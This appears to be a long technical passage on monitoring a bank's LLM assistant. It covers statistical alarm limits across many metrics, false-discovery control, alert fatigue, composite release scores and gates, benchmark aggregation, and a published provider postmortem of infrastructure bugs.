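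Evidence from live systems is scarce. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production. An operator therefore has to test its own detector. One of Şenol's detectors never raised an alarm because of a programming error, and an operator could easily have taken that to mean nothing was wrong. The bank can check for this kind of error by adding artificial failures to stored samples and confirming that the alarm goes off.

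Checking the false-alarm rate takes more data. If a detector raises no alarm in n periods without a change, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate per period is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After 12 such periods the bound is still 22%, and it takes 59 to bring it below 5%.

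## Too many metrics: false alarms and ignored alerts

A detector that works well on one metric can become useless when an operator applies it to 40. If the bank tests its 40 metrics every day at the 5% level, it gets 40 × 0.05 = 2 false alarms a day on average. If the metrics are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm a day is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. If the bank tests each metric separately in ten slices of traffic, it runs 400 tests and gets an average of 20 false alarms a day.

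Control charts are much stricter than a 5% test, but their false alarms also become more frequent as charts are added. One chart like the bank's gives a false alarm about every 740 days, 40 give one about every 18 days, and 400 give one about every two days.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a regression, or lasting fall in quality, begins on one day in 100. Over 1,000 days, that makes 10 days when a regression begins and 990 when none does. If the bank's whole suite has a false-alarm rate of 5% a day and detects 80% of regressions on the day they begin, the bank will have about 50 days with a false alarm and 8 with a real one. Only about 14% of the days with an alarm (8 of 58) will have a real one.

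The table repeats this calculation for other false-alarm rates. The last column shows how many conversations one error-free metric needs for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3%, if all 40 metrics share the false-alarm rate equally.

| False-alarm rate of the suite, per day | False-alarm days in 1,000 | Real alarm days in 1,000 | Share real | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
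| 87% (5% per metric) | 863 | 10 | 1% | 1,400 |
| 5% | 50 | 8 | 14% | 3,200 |
| 0.8% | 8 | 8 | 50% | 4,100 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 8 | 89% | 5,100 |

(In the first row, the suite raises an alarm on nearly every day with a regression, but often because of a metric that the regression did not affect.)

Stricter limits are well worth the extra data when a regression is large. The bank can raise the share of alarms that are real from 1% to 50% by using about three times as many conversations, roughly its daily sample. Small regressions and imperfect judges require more conversations. At the 0.8% rate, detecting a rise to 2.3% takes about 43,000 conversations, or 11 days of samples. Detecting the rise to 3% with the bank's policy judge takes about 14,400, or nearly four days.

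### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

Standard statistical procedures for setting limits across many tests start from p-values. A metric's p-value is the probability of a score at least as bad as the observed one if nothing has changed. Here are invented p-values for eight of the bank's metrics on a day when the old fee table is causing wrong answers.

| Metric | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Flagged by Bonferroni | Flagged by Benjamini–Hochberg |
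|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages come from current documents | 0.001 | 0.00625 | Yes | Yes |
| Answer agrees with current policy | 0.014 | 0.0125 | No | Yes |
| Customer asks for a human agent | 0.017 | 0.01875 | No | Yes |
| Response time | 0.030 | 0.025 | No | No |
| Needless refusals | 0.040 | 0.03125 | No | No |
| Passages support the answer | 0.21 | 0.0375 | No | No |
| Failed calls to the provider | 0.48 | 0.04375 | No | No |
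| Loan answers without the required warning | 0.83 | 0.05 | No | No |

Without a correction, the bank would flag the first five metrics, although the old fee table has not affected response times or refusals.

The Bonferroni procedure divides the 5% level by the number of tests and compares every p-value with the result, here 0.05/8 = 0.00625. It controls the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false alarm among the tests.

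The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values and compares the i-th smallest with a limit of i × 0.05/8. It finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then flags that metric and every metric with a smaller p-value. It therefore flags the second metric, even though that metric's p-value is slightly above its own limit. The procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged metrics that have not changed (counted as zero when it flags nothing).

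Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022) give the reasoning in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, a review of the field. If the bank flags every p-value up to a threshold s, it can expect at most 8 × s false alarms. Dividing 8 × s by the number of flagged metrics gives a cautious estimate of the share that are false. At s = 0.017 the estimate is 8 × 0.017 / 3 = 4.5%, which is acceptable, but at s = 0.040 it rises to 8 × 0.040 / 5 = 6.4%, which is too high.

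With a false discovery rate of 5%, more than 5% of all alarms can still be false. On a quiet day, when no metric has really changed, every alarm is false, so the false share is 100% if anything is flagged and zero otherwise. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the average at 5% by raising alarms on at most 5% of quiet days, just as Bonferroni does. If a regression occurred on one day in 100, most days with alarms would still be quiet days. When several metrics really have changed, Benjamini–Hochberg flags more of them than Bonferroni does.

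Both procedures reduce power. A metric with 80% power at the 5% level has about 30% once Bonferroni divides that level by 40. Robertson and colleagues compared several procedures on 172,328 p-values from a database of mouse genetics. Uncorrected testing flagged 35,575 effects and Benjamini–Hochberg flagged 12,907. Alpha-spending, a relative of Bonferroni for an unlimited number of tests, flagged 795. Nobody knows which of these effects are real, so the counts measure each procedure's strictness but not its accuracy.

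### What correlation changes

The bank's metrics are correlated. Customers who receive wrong answers are more likely to ask for a human agent, so a day that by chance has many difficult questions can worsen both scores. Correlation leaves the average number of false alarms at two a day but makes them occur together. If the 40 metrics were four groups of ten identical ones, the chance of any false alarm on a given day would fall from 87% to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, but false alarms would come ten at a time.

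The Bonferroni correction is valid however the metrics are correlated, but it is stricter than necessary when they overlap. If the bank's 40 metrics fell into four groups, with identical metrics within each group, the bank could divide the 5% level by 4 instead of 40. This is another reason to remove near-duplicates when choosing metrics.

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and some forms of positive correlation. A stricter version holds under any correlation by dividing every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For 40 metrics the divisor is about 4.3, so the stricter version has considerably less power to detect real changes.

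### Tests that arrive in a stream

Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg need all the p-values at once, but the bank runs 14,600 tests a year and cannot wait until the end of the year to decide which alarms to raise. Online procedures set a limit for each test using only the results so far. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) describes an early one, alpha-investing, as a budget that each test uses up in part and each alarm adds to. Alarms can add to the budget because the false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false, so the procedure can allow more false alarms when it raises more alarms in total.

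A later procedure, LORD++, sets the limit for test t as

αₜ = w₀ γ(t) + (α − w₀) γ(t − τ₁) + α [γ(t − τ₂) + γ(t − τ₃) + …]

Here α is the target false discovery rate, w₀ is the starting budget, and τ₁, τ₂, … are the numbers of the tests that raised earlier alarms. The γ values are decreasing fractions that add up to 1, and each alarm's term counts only after that alarm. With α = 0.05, w₀ = 0.025 and γ(t) = 1/(t(t + 1)), the limit for the first test is 0.0125. After 99 tests without an alarm, the limit falls to 0.0000025. If the first alarm comes at test 10, the limit for test 11 rises back to about 0.0127.

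The shrinking limit is a serious flaw for monitoring. In *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021) note that real anomalies typically make up less than 1% of observations. After a long quiet period, the limit is so close to zero that the procedure misses almost every anomaly, which is called alpha-death. The opposite problem, piggybacking, follows a run of real alarms. If the bank has a bad week, those alarms build up a budget that makes the limits much looser, and false alarms can surge the week after.

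Rebjock and colleagues discount old alarms by multiplying each alarm's weight by δ at every later test. With δ = 0.99, an alarm from 69 tests ago counts half as much as a new one. In their version of LORD, the limit never falls below αη(1 − δ), where η is a constant that smooths the calculation. With the same δ, α = 0.1 and η = 1, this floor is 0.001. In simulations with 20,000 observations each, the standard procedures detected almost nothing when anomalies were very rare. Their versions still detected a substantial fraction, though more of the alarms were false. These versions control only a false discovery rate that gives old alarms less weight.

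They also do not outperform a well-chosen fixed limit. In the same kind of simulation, both approaches offered similar trade-offs between missed anomalies and false alarms. The online procedure does let the operator choose the tolerable share of false alarms in advance, without labelled data. The bank can get much of this benefit by estimating how often regressions occur and setting a fixed limit, as in the table of alarm days.

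If the bank wants an online procedure, one that tests in batches suits a daily suite best. Robertson and colleagues describe versions that apply Benjamini–Hochberg within each batch and carry the error budget from one batch to the next. These have more power than procedures that decide on one test at a time, but the basic versions assume independent p-values. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence* (2021) proves that LORD and SAFFRON still control the false discovery rate when nearby tests are positively correlated. This is reassuring for overlapping metrics, though the bank would have to check that its correlations meet the proof's conditions.

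### Watching many metrics for a lasting change

Online testing procedures treat each p-value as a test of a separate hypothesis, but the bank tests the same 40 metrics for changes every day. In *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) find a conflict in this setting between detecting changes quickly and controlling the false discovery rate. A detector with a finite average time between false alarms will eventually raise one even if nothing ever changes. If an operator waits for that alarm and reports it, the false discovery rate is 100%, however long the wait. A procedure can avoid this by becoming stricter over time, but *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) points out that it then reacts slowly to late changes.

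Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose to limit the error relative to the length of monitoring. Their measure, error over patience, is the largest possible value of

error rate when monitoring stops / expected time until it stops

over all stopping rules with a finite expected duration and all patterns of change. If the bank wants a false discovery rate of at most 10% for reports it makes after 100 days on average, it sets the limit at 0.10/100 = 0.001 per day. This also guarantees an average of at least 1,000 days before the first false alarm when nothing changes.

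To stay within the limit, the operator keeps a running measure of evidence for each metric, similar to the gambler's wealth in a betting test but with a new bet starting every day. With 40 metrics, the evidence for a single metric must reach 40/0.001 = 40,000 to raise an alarm. If four metrics have changed, the evidence for each must reach only 10,000. The metrics can be correlated as long as each measure of evidence stays valid when the operator uses all 40 metrics to decide when to stop.

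Raising the limit 40-fold to monitor many metrics adds little delay when the regressions that matter are large, because evidence grows exponentially after a change. In the earlier betting example, the higher limit adds about 1,700 conversations, less than half a day's sample, to the time needed to detect a rise from 2% to 3%. For a rise from 2% to 2.3%, it adds about 16,800 conversations, or four days.

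### Why people stop responding

With two false alerts a day and one regression in 100 days, an engineer has about 200 false alerts to investigate for each real one. If each investigation takes half an hour, that is 100 hours of work. Unless catching the regression early saves more time than that, the engineer is right to ignore the alerts. But the engineer may keep ignoring them even after the bank has improved its limits.

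Practitioners call this problem alert fatigue. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 15 of the 94 sources report trouble with alert quality and thresholds, including alerts so frequent that engineers become desensitised to them. Nineteen sources address some aspect of the problem, mostly with statistical detectors or limits that adapt to the data. Naveed and colleagues still consider three tasks unsolved: reducing repeated and false alerts, merging alerts with the same cause, and separating urgent alerts from those that can wait.

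The review reports complaints of alert fatigue but does not establish how many false alerts cause it or how much it slows people's responses. Only two of the sources evaluate a monitoring approach with a user study, and the review covers machine learning generally, not just language models. Any claim that engineers ignore a fixed percentage of alerts therefore needs evidence from the organisation in question.

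The bank can collect its own data on how staff respond to alerts. Its software can record when each alert goes out, when someone first opens a trace, and whether the investigation finds a fault. If the typical delay is 10 minutes in weeks with two alerts and three hours in weeks with fifteen, fatigue is a likely cause, although busy weeks may also have other problems that compete for attention. A better test is to trigger the alarm with artificial failures at random times and measure the response. Staff should know that these drills take place, but not when.

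### Three tiers of metrics

The bank can have a few of its 40 metrics page staff (alert them immediately, even at night), review others once a day, and keep the rest for investigations.

| Tier | Metrics | When the bank raises an alert | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page | 4: agreement with policy, requests for a human agent, current documents, failed calls to the provider | Each metric has a 0.2% chance of a false alarm per day | An engineer looks within 30 minutes, at any hour |
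| Daily review | 12 more, plus the four paging metrics in each of ten slices | Benjamini–Hochberg across all 52 tests | One person goes through the flagged metrics each morning |
| Diagnosis | 24 | No daily alerts | Engineers consult the scores during an investigation |

The page tier has a false alarm about every 125 days. With 80% power and a regression on one day in 100, about half of its alarm days are real. It needs only about 3,000 conversations to detect a rise from 2% to 3%, compared with 4,100 if all 40 metrics had to share the same false-alarm rate. The daily review produces more false alarms, but each one costs a few minutes in the morning instead of a night's sleep. (Merging metrics into a single score would also reduce the number of tests, but it can hide which one has changed.)

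Slices belong in the daily review because they have little data. A slice with a tenth of the traffic contributes 400 conversations a day. If the bank applied Bonferroni to all 400 combinations of metric and slice, it would need about 4,300 conversations from that slice to detect a rise from 2% to 3% in one metric, which would take about 11 days to collect. Testing only four metrics by slice makes the limits less strict. The bank could also page someone about one especially sensitive slice, such as loan advice.

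Every alert in the first two tiers needs an owner and written instructions for responding to it. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, thirty sources report organisational problems such as unclear responsibilities, twice as many as report trouble with alerts and thresholds. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops asked for thresholds that would trigger a review or a corrective action. For the metric on current documents, the bank might instruct the document team to list the outdated passages retrieved that day, remove them from the search index, and rerun the affected test questions. If more than 50 customers had received a wrong figure, the team would tell the complaints department. Anyone who cannot write such instructions for a metric should move it to the diagnosis tier.

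One person should also combine alerts that share a cause. The old fee table, for example, triggers alerts on three metrics in one day. If each metric's owner investigates separately, three teams will look for the same outdated document.

### The case for keeping many metrics

An engineer might object that any metric the bank drops could be the only one to reveal the next fault. The objection has some merit, because a metric that seems useless for two years may prove useful in the third.

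Tiers fully resolve the part of this objection about diagnosis. A metric without alerts cannot cause a false alarm, so keeping it takes only computing and maintenance. When an alert about wrong answers arrives, the metric's history can show whether retrieval or the model changed first. The bank can postpone this work by storing traces and scoring them when needed, provided it does not have to delete them for privacy reasons and the judge model is still available.

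A regression that affects only a diagnosis metric can continue unnoticed for months. To reduce this risk, the bank can test the 24 diagnosis metrics together once a week, using that week's sample of 28,000 conversations. Even with the 5% significance level divided by 24, the test has about a 75% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 2.3% in an error-free metric. If the metrics are independent, the weekly test gives a false alarm about once in 20 weeks.

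Rare, severe failures need different treatment, because a single case matters and no trend will appear. Suppose a rule checks for one customer's balance in another customer's conversation and wrongly flags one conversation in 10,000. With 100,000 conversations a day, it produces about 10 false flags daily, too many to page someone for each. A judge model could discard most of them, but a judge that misses 20% of failures would also discard one real leak in five. Staff can read ten short conversations in less than half an hour, so the bank adds the flagged conversations to the daily review and pages the security team when a person confirms a leak. This can delay the page by up to a day.

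### Retiring metrics

Twice a year, the bank can list the alerts from each metric and count how many led anyone to change something. If none of 30 alerts led to a change, the 95% upper bound on the share worth acting on is about 10%, which is a good reason to stop alerting on that metric. With ten alerts and no changes, the bound is 26%, so the bank should wait for more alerts before deciding. It should also check that staff investigated the alerts, because a count of zero may be due to alert fatigue rather than a bad metric.

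A metric that has never raised an alert may still be useful. If it is meant to detect a failure that happens once every two years on average, there is a 78% chance that six months will pass without that failure. The bank should test the metric with artificial failures and keep it if the alarm works. It should delete a metric altogether only when the metric no longer tracks a failure that matters, or when another one measures the same thing.

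## Combining metrics into a decision

The bank eventually has to turn its metrics into a single decision, such as whether to release a new version of the assistant. The software that controls a canary release needs a yes or no, and a manager who compares versions every week does not want to weigh 40 numbers each time. A composite score, one number computed from several metrics, can also reveal a broad decline that no single metric shows. If four independent metrics each fall by one standard deviation, none stands out, but their average falls by two of its own standard deviations.

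*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced Stanford's HELM collection of tests, left a single overall score to future work. It argued that priorities depend on the use, so an organisation that runs a model on phones should care more about efficiency. The bank has only one use in mind, so a composite score is easier to defend, but how it combines the metrics can still determine the decision.

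### A release that the composite approves

Suppose the bank rewrites the assistant's standing instructions and compares the new version with the current one on four scores. The safety score comes from an offline evaluation with 1,000 hazardous prompts, such as requests for another customer's balance. Customers rarely send such requests, so the failure rate is far lower in live traffic than in the evaluation.

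| Score, from 0 to 1 | Weight | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (rating by a judge model) | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Groundedness (share of claims supported) | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Speed (share of answers within three seconds) | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Safety (share of hazardous prompts handled safely) | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Weighted mean | | 0.829 | 0.864 |

The composite rises, although safety failures have gone from 1% to 10% of the hazardous prompts.

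With weights of 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.1 on safety, a one-point gain in helpfulness offsets a four-point loss in safety. Here, the gains in helpfulness and speed add 0.044 to the composite, while the loss of safety subtracts only 0.009. Safety would have to fall to 0.55 before the composite stopped showing an improvement. Whoever set the weights accepted that trade-off without noticing, though nobody at the bank would agree to it.

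Raising the safety weight above 0.35 and shrinking the other three weights in proportion would block this version. Even then, a large enough gain in speed could offset the drop in safety.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes two assumptions behind any weighted sum of metrics. Commensurability means that a step of 0.05 represents the same amount of improvement on each metric. Putting the metrics on a scale from 0 to 1 does not ensure this. Compensability means that a gain on one metric can make up for a failure on another. In the paper's example of a legal assistant, a high calculation score does not make up for a citation that nobody can find.

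Weights are also meaningful only relative to the range of each score. The bank might decide that no usable version scores below 0.90 on safety, and stretch the scale so that 0.90 becomes 0 while 1.00 stays at 1. With the same four weights, the current version then scores 0.820 and the new one 0.774, so the decision reverses. The bank should therefore ask staff how much helpfulness they would give up to avoid a specific rise in safety failures, rather than how important safety is in general.

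### What the other rules decide

A rule that allows less compensation might solve this problem. The table applies the main candidate rules to the same scores, where xⱼ is the score on metric j and wⱼ is its weight.

| Rule | Formula | Current | New | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | Σ wⱼxⱼ | 0.829 | 0.864 | Release |
| Weighted geometric mean | Π xⱼ^wⱼ | 0.824 | 0.863 | Release |
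| Weighted harmonic mean | 1 / Σ (wⱼ/xⱼ) | 0.820 | 0.862 | Release |
| Worst score | min xⱼ | 0.70 | 0.80 | Release |
| Weighted win rate | Σ wⱼ × (1 for a win, ½ for a tie, 0 for a loss) | 0.25 | 0.75 | Release |
| Gate on safety | Block if safety is below 0.98 | Pass | Fail | Block |

Only the gate, a rule that blocks a release when one metric crosses a limit, stops the new version.

The three means and the worst score are all power means, (Σ wⱼxⱼᵖ)^(1/p). *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) orders them by how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The arithmetic mean (p = 1) allows the most offsetting, followed by the geometric mean (the limit at p = 0), the harmonic mean (p = −1) and the worst score (the limit as p approaches minus infinity). Lowering p gives low scores more influence, which helps when a weakness shows up as a low score. In an example from *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark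 for generated videos, the profiles (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0.75, 0.05) both have an arithmetic mean of 0.6, but their geometric means are 0.600 and 0.335.

The bank's problem is different because a safety score of 0.90 is terrible but still higher than the helpfulness and speed scores. A lower p makes gains in those two scores count for more, and the release passes under every rule in the family from p = 1 downwards. The worst-score rule depends only on speed, which has improved. As *VAHBench* notes, this rule also ignores any progress on the other metrics.

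The result can depend on how the bank expresses safety, because the same change is a 9% fall in the success rate and a tenfold rise in the failure rate. *PRISM* (2025), a study of retrieval from financial documents, takes the geometric mean of each metric's ratio to its deployment requirement. For a metric where lower is better, it divides the limit by the measured value. With a limit of 2% on safety failures, the bank's ratio drops from 2 to 0.2, and the geometric composite falls by 16% instead of rising by 5%. The ratios also don't depend on units, so measuring time in seconds or milliseconds gives the same value.

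A high ratio on one metric can still fully offset a low ratio on another, although *PRISM* claims that this cannot happen when the shortfall is severe. With three equally weighted ratios, halving one divides the composite by about 1.26, and doubling another multiplies it by the same amount. The bank could prevent this by capping every ratio at 1, so that only a version that meets every requirement scores 1.

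A geometric mean also falls to zero if any one metric is zero. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use language models, rescales each metric so that the worst organisation gets 0 and the best gets 1, then replaces each zero with 10⁻⁹. The choice of floor has a large effect on the composite score of any organisation with a zero. For a metric with a weight of 0.1, a floor of 10⁻⁹ multiplies the composite by 0.13, while a floor of 0.01 multiplies it by 0.63. The index makes better use of the geometric mean by comparing it with the arithmetic mean. A large gap between the two shows that strong metrics are offsetting a weak one in the arithmetic mean.

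The choice of mean matters more in a release decision than published comparisons suggest. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of how models handle long texts, ranked 26 models with harmonic, arithmetic and geometric means, and no model moved by more than three places. *PRISM-VLM* (2026) ranked 42 small models that process images and text, and the rank correlation between its harmonic mean and the other rules was at least 0.94. Such agreement is likely when the models differ widely and the better ones are better at most things. A release decision compares two similar versions, often after a change that improved one quality at the expense of another.

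### HELM's mean win rate

Averaging scores is awkward when the metrics have different units. Ranks avoid this problem, since a rule based on ranks needs to know only which model did better on each test. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *HELM Lite*, a smaller version of HELM, chose the mean win rate for this reason:

mean win rate of a model = average over tests of (rivals it beats on the test / number of rivals)

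The result depends on which models are in the comparison. Suppose a bank compares two providers' models, A and B, on five tests. It then adds C, a smaller model from B's provider that does slightly worse than B on every test.

| Model | Scores on the five tests | Mean score | Win rate without C | Win rate with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 90, 90, 70, 70 | 82 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 80, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 80 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
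| C | 79, 79, 79, 79, 79 | 79 | | 0.2 |

Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tests, and B wins the other two. If model C is added, B beats it on all five tests and A beats it on only three. B then leads A by seven total wins to six, although neither model's answers have changed.

In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) found that the top two models in HELM, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether the comparison included the weaker Cohere Medium. They expect such cases to be common because developers often release several sizes of a model with similar strengths. A developer could also push a model to the top by submitting many slightly worse copies of it.

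In 2025, Xu, Mai and Liang, in *HELM Capabilities*, went back to a mean score. They gave the dependence on other models as one reason. The other was that tiny differences in score can reverse ranks and so change the win rate. (HELM has been in maintenance mode since June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the project's documentation.)

The bank is choosing between only two versions of its assistant, so a third model can't affect the result. But ranks ignore the size of each difference. A tenfold rise in safety failures counts as one lost comparison, and a slight gain in speed would cancel it if the two metrics had equal weights.

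### Benchmarks as elections

Researchers have studied these problems by treating a benchmark as an election, with tests as voters and models as candidates. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) proposed replacing average scores with voting rules. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) applied several such rules to 37 models on 39 HELM tests, where the scores were not comparable and some were missing. In that data, code-davinci-002 beat every other model in pairwise majority votes.

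No voting rule works well in every case. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. It concerns rules that turn any possible set of rankings of three or more models into one overall ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- no single test dictates the overall ranking
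- if every test ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too
- the overall order of A and B depends only on how the tests order those two

The mean win rate violates the last condition, as the example with C shows.

Arrow's theorem does not cover averages of scores, so Zhang and Hardt measured the stability of seven benchmarks that average scores across tests. They simulated replacing some of a test's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that test but keeps their order, so it arguably should not affect the overall ranking. They searched for the combination of noise levels across tests that changed the overall ranking most.

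The ranking was less stable when the tests disagreed more about the models, with a correlation of 0.96 between disagreement and instability. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, where disagreement was 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, the worst mixture reversed the order of 54% of model pairs. On GLUE, an older benchmark whose tests resemble one another, disagreement was 0.16 and the worst mixture reversed 11%. Ordinary label errors would reverse fewer pairs than these worst cases.

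Shrinking the gaps on one test has the same effect on the ranking as lowering that test's weight, so the experiment also measures how much a ranking depends on its weights. A composite of near-duplicate metrics will therefore give the bank a stable ranking but little information beyond any one of them, while a ranking from metrics that measure different qualities will depend more on the weights.

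Metrics can also be treated as voters that each rank the models. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) does this with accuracy, response time and answer length for three models that had answered questions about formal logic. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. Each model therefore beat one of the others by two metrics to one, so majority voting produced a cycle with no winner. A search through combinations of three metrics found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects tested.

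Cycles cannot occur if the models can be arranged on a line, for example from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each metric's scores peak at one point and fall with distance from it. Of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, 1,426 met this condition in all 57 subjects. An operator can check for this condition before relying on majority votes.

Rules also differ in how easily a developer can manipulate them. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of a benchmark's tests a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. On a suite of 24 reasoning tasks, a typical model needed 13 tasks under the arithmetic mean and 22 under the mean win rate. The calculation assumes that training on a test produces a perfect score, which favours the developer. It also leaves out the trick of adding weak copies, to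 which the win rate is especially vulnerable, so the result does not make the win rate the safest rule overall. (Operators face a similar problem when staff tune a system to its own composite.)

### Unusual combinations of normal scores

Composites and gates judge whether scores are good enough. A multivariate control chart detects days when the scores, taken together, differ from those in the reference window. The usual chart plots T², a statistic that Harold Hotelling introduced in 1931:

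T² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the list of the day's scores and m is the list of their averages in the reference window. S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each score varies and how each pair varies together. For two metrics, the formula reduces to

T² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the day's deviations in standard deviations and ρ is the correlation between the metrics.

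Suppose the daily share of answers that contradict policy and the daily share of customers who ask for a human agent have a correlation of 0.8. One day, policy errors are 1.5 standard deviations above average and requests for an agent are 1.5 below. Neither would trigger an alarm on its own chart, because deviations this large occur on about 13% of days. But T² is 22.5, above the limit of 11.8 that it would exceed about once in 370 days if the metrics were normally distributed. If both metrics had been 1.5 above average, T² would have been only 2.5. More wrong answers usually lead to more requests for an agent, so the opposite pattern suggests that something is preventing customers from reaching one, such as a broken handover tool.

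However, the chart does not identify that cause. T² does not distinguish improvement from deterioration, so an unexpected improvement can also trigger the alarm. There is also no unique way to divide T² between the metrics. If the engineer starts with policy errors, they account for 2.25 of the total, and requests for an agent, given those errors, account for the other 20.25. Starting with requests for an agent swaps the two figures. The relation between the metrics has changed, and the engineer has to read traces to find out why.

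The T² chart becomes weaker as metrics are added. With 40 metrics, the bank needs at least 41 days of data to compute S⁻¹ at all, and many more to estimate it reliably. Even with unlimited reference data, the limit for 40 independent metrics would be about 69. The 39 unchanged metrics contribute 39 on average, so a fault that affects only one metric has to move it by about 5.5 standard deviations, compared with 3 on its own chart. T² is more useful for small groups of related metrics, alongside their separate charts. Small groups still need a long enough reference window, because with two metrics, a 30-day window raises the limit from 11.8 to about 15.8.

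### A decision rule for the bank

The bank can set a separate gate for each metric that must not be traded off against other metrics, such as safety on hazardous prompts and the required warning in loan answers. It can then combine the remaining metrics, such as helpfulness, groundedness and speed, into a composite. Groundedness is a borderline case, because an unsupported claim about a fee can cost a customer money. The bank could keep it in the composite and also set a minimum for it.

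A gate needs a rule for handling uncertainty in measured rates. Suppose the limit for safety failures is 2%, and a version fails on 4 of 100 hazardous prompts. The one-sided 95% confidence bounds on its failure rate are 1.4% and 8.9%. A gate that blocks only when the lower bound exceeds the limit would let this version through. For harms, the bank should instead require the upper bound to be below the limit, so that a lack of data counts against the release.

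The size of the test therefore matters. Five failures in 500 prompts and ten in 1,000 are both 1%, but the upper bounds are 2.1% and 1.7%, so only the larger test passes. A version with a true failure rate of 1% would pass about 79% of the time with 1,000 prompts and about 98% with 2,000. For a limit of 0.1%, the bank would need about 3,000 prompts with no failures.

Each added gate makes it more likely that a good version will be rejected. If a good version has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent gates, about 40% of good versions will fail at least one, so the bank should use gates only for serious harms. It should also compare each gated metric with the current version, because a gate doesn't catch changes within its limit, such as a rise in safety failures from 0.2% to 1%.

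Suppose engineers repair the new version until its safety score is back at 0.99. The new version now passes the gate, but the repair has changed its other scores.

| Score | Weight | Current version | Repaired version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4/9 | 0.80 | 0.82 | +0.02 |
| Groundedness | 3/9 | 0.90 | 0.87 | −0.03 |
| Speed | 2/9 | 0.70 | 0.74 | +0.04 |
| Composite | | 0.811 | 0.819 | +0.008 |

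The weights are the old ones, rescaled to add up to 1 with safety excluded. The release page should always show the components next to the composite, because the composite rose by 0.008 even though groundedness fell. Litmus, by Gupta and colleagues, goes further and leaves out an overall score.

The bank then varies the weight on groundedness, keeping the weights on helpfulness and speed in their ratio of two to one. The repaired version stays ahead until the groundedness weight rises from its current 0.33 to 0.47. If the staff responsible for complaints would set that weight at 0.50 and the product team would set it at 0.25, they disagree about what customers need, and they can't use the composite to resolve that.

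The gain could also be due to chance. Suppose the bank scores 4,000 conversations with each version during a canary release, and the composite for a single conversation has a standard deviation of 0.25. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.008 ± 0.011, which includes zero. The bank can extend the canary release to narrow the interval, but even with four times as many conversations the margin would be about 0.005. Meanwhile, the two teams can read the answers whose groundedness fell and decide whether the unsupported claims would mislead a customer.

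## What the metrics missed in two published incidents

Anthropic ran evaluations and canary releases but still served worse answers for weeks in the late summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026. Both times, user complaints led the company to the faults, and it then published an account of what went wrong and why its tests missed it. Outsiders can't check most of the figures, but few providers have described their failures in so much detail.

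### August and September 2025: three infrastructure bugs

Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chips and offers them directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), users began to report worse answers in early August. The reports looked like normal variation in feedback at first, so the company began investigating only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent, and it found three separate bugs.

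The oldest fault was a routing error. From 5 August, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for an upcoming feature that would let the model take in a million tokens of text at once. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing (how requests are spread over servers) sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, and it reached Amazon's service by 18 September.

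A small share of requests can affect many users because each user makes many requests. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted at random, a user who made 45 requests would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted (1 − 0.992⁴⁵). However, Anthropic's routing was "sticky": follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

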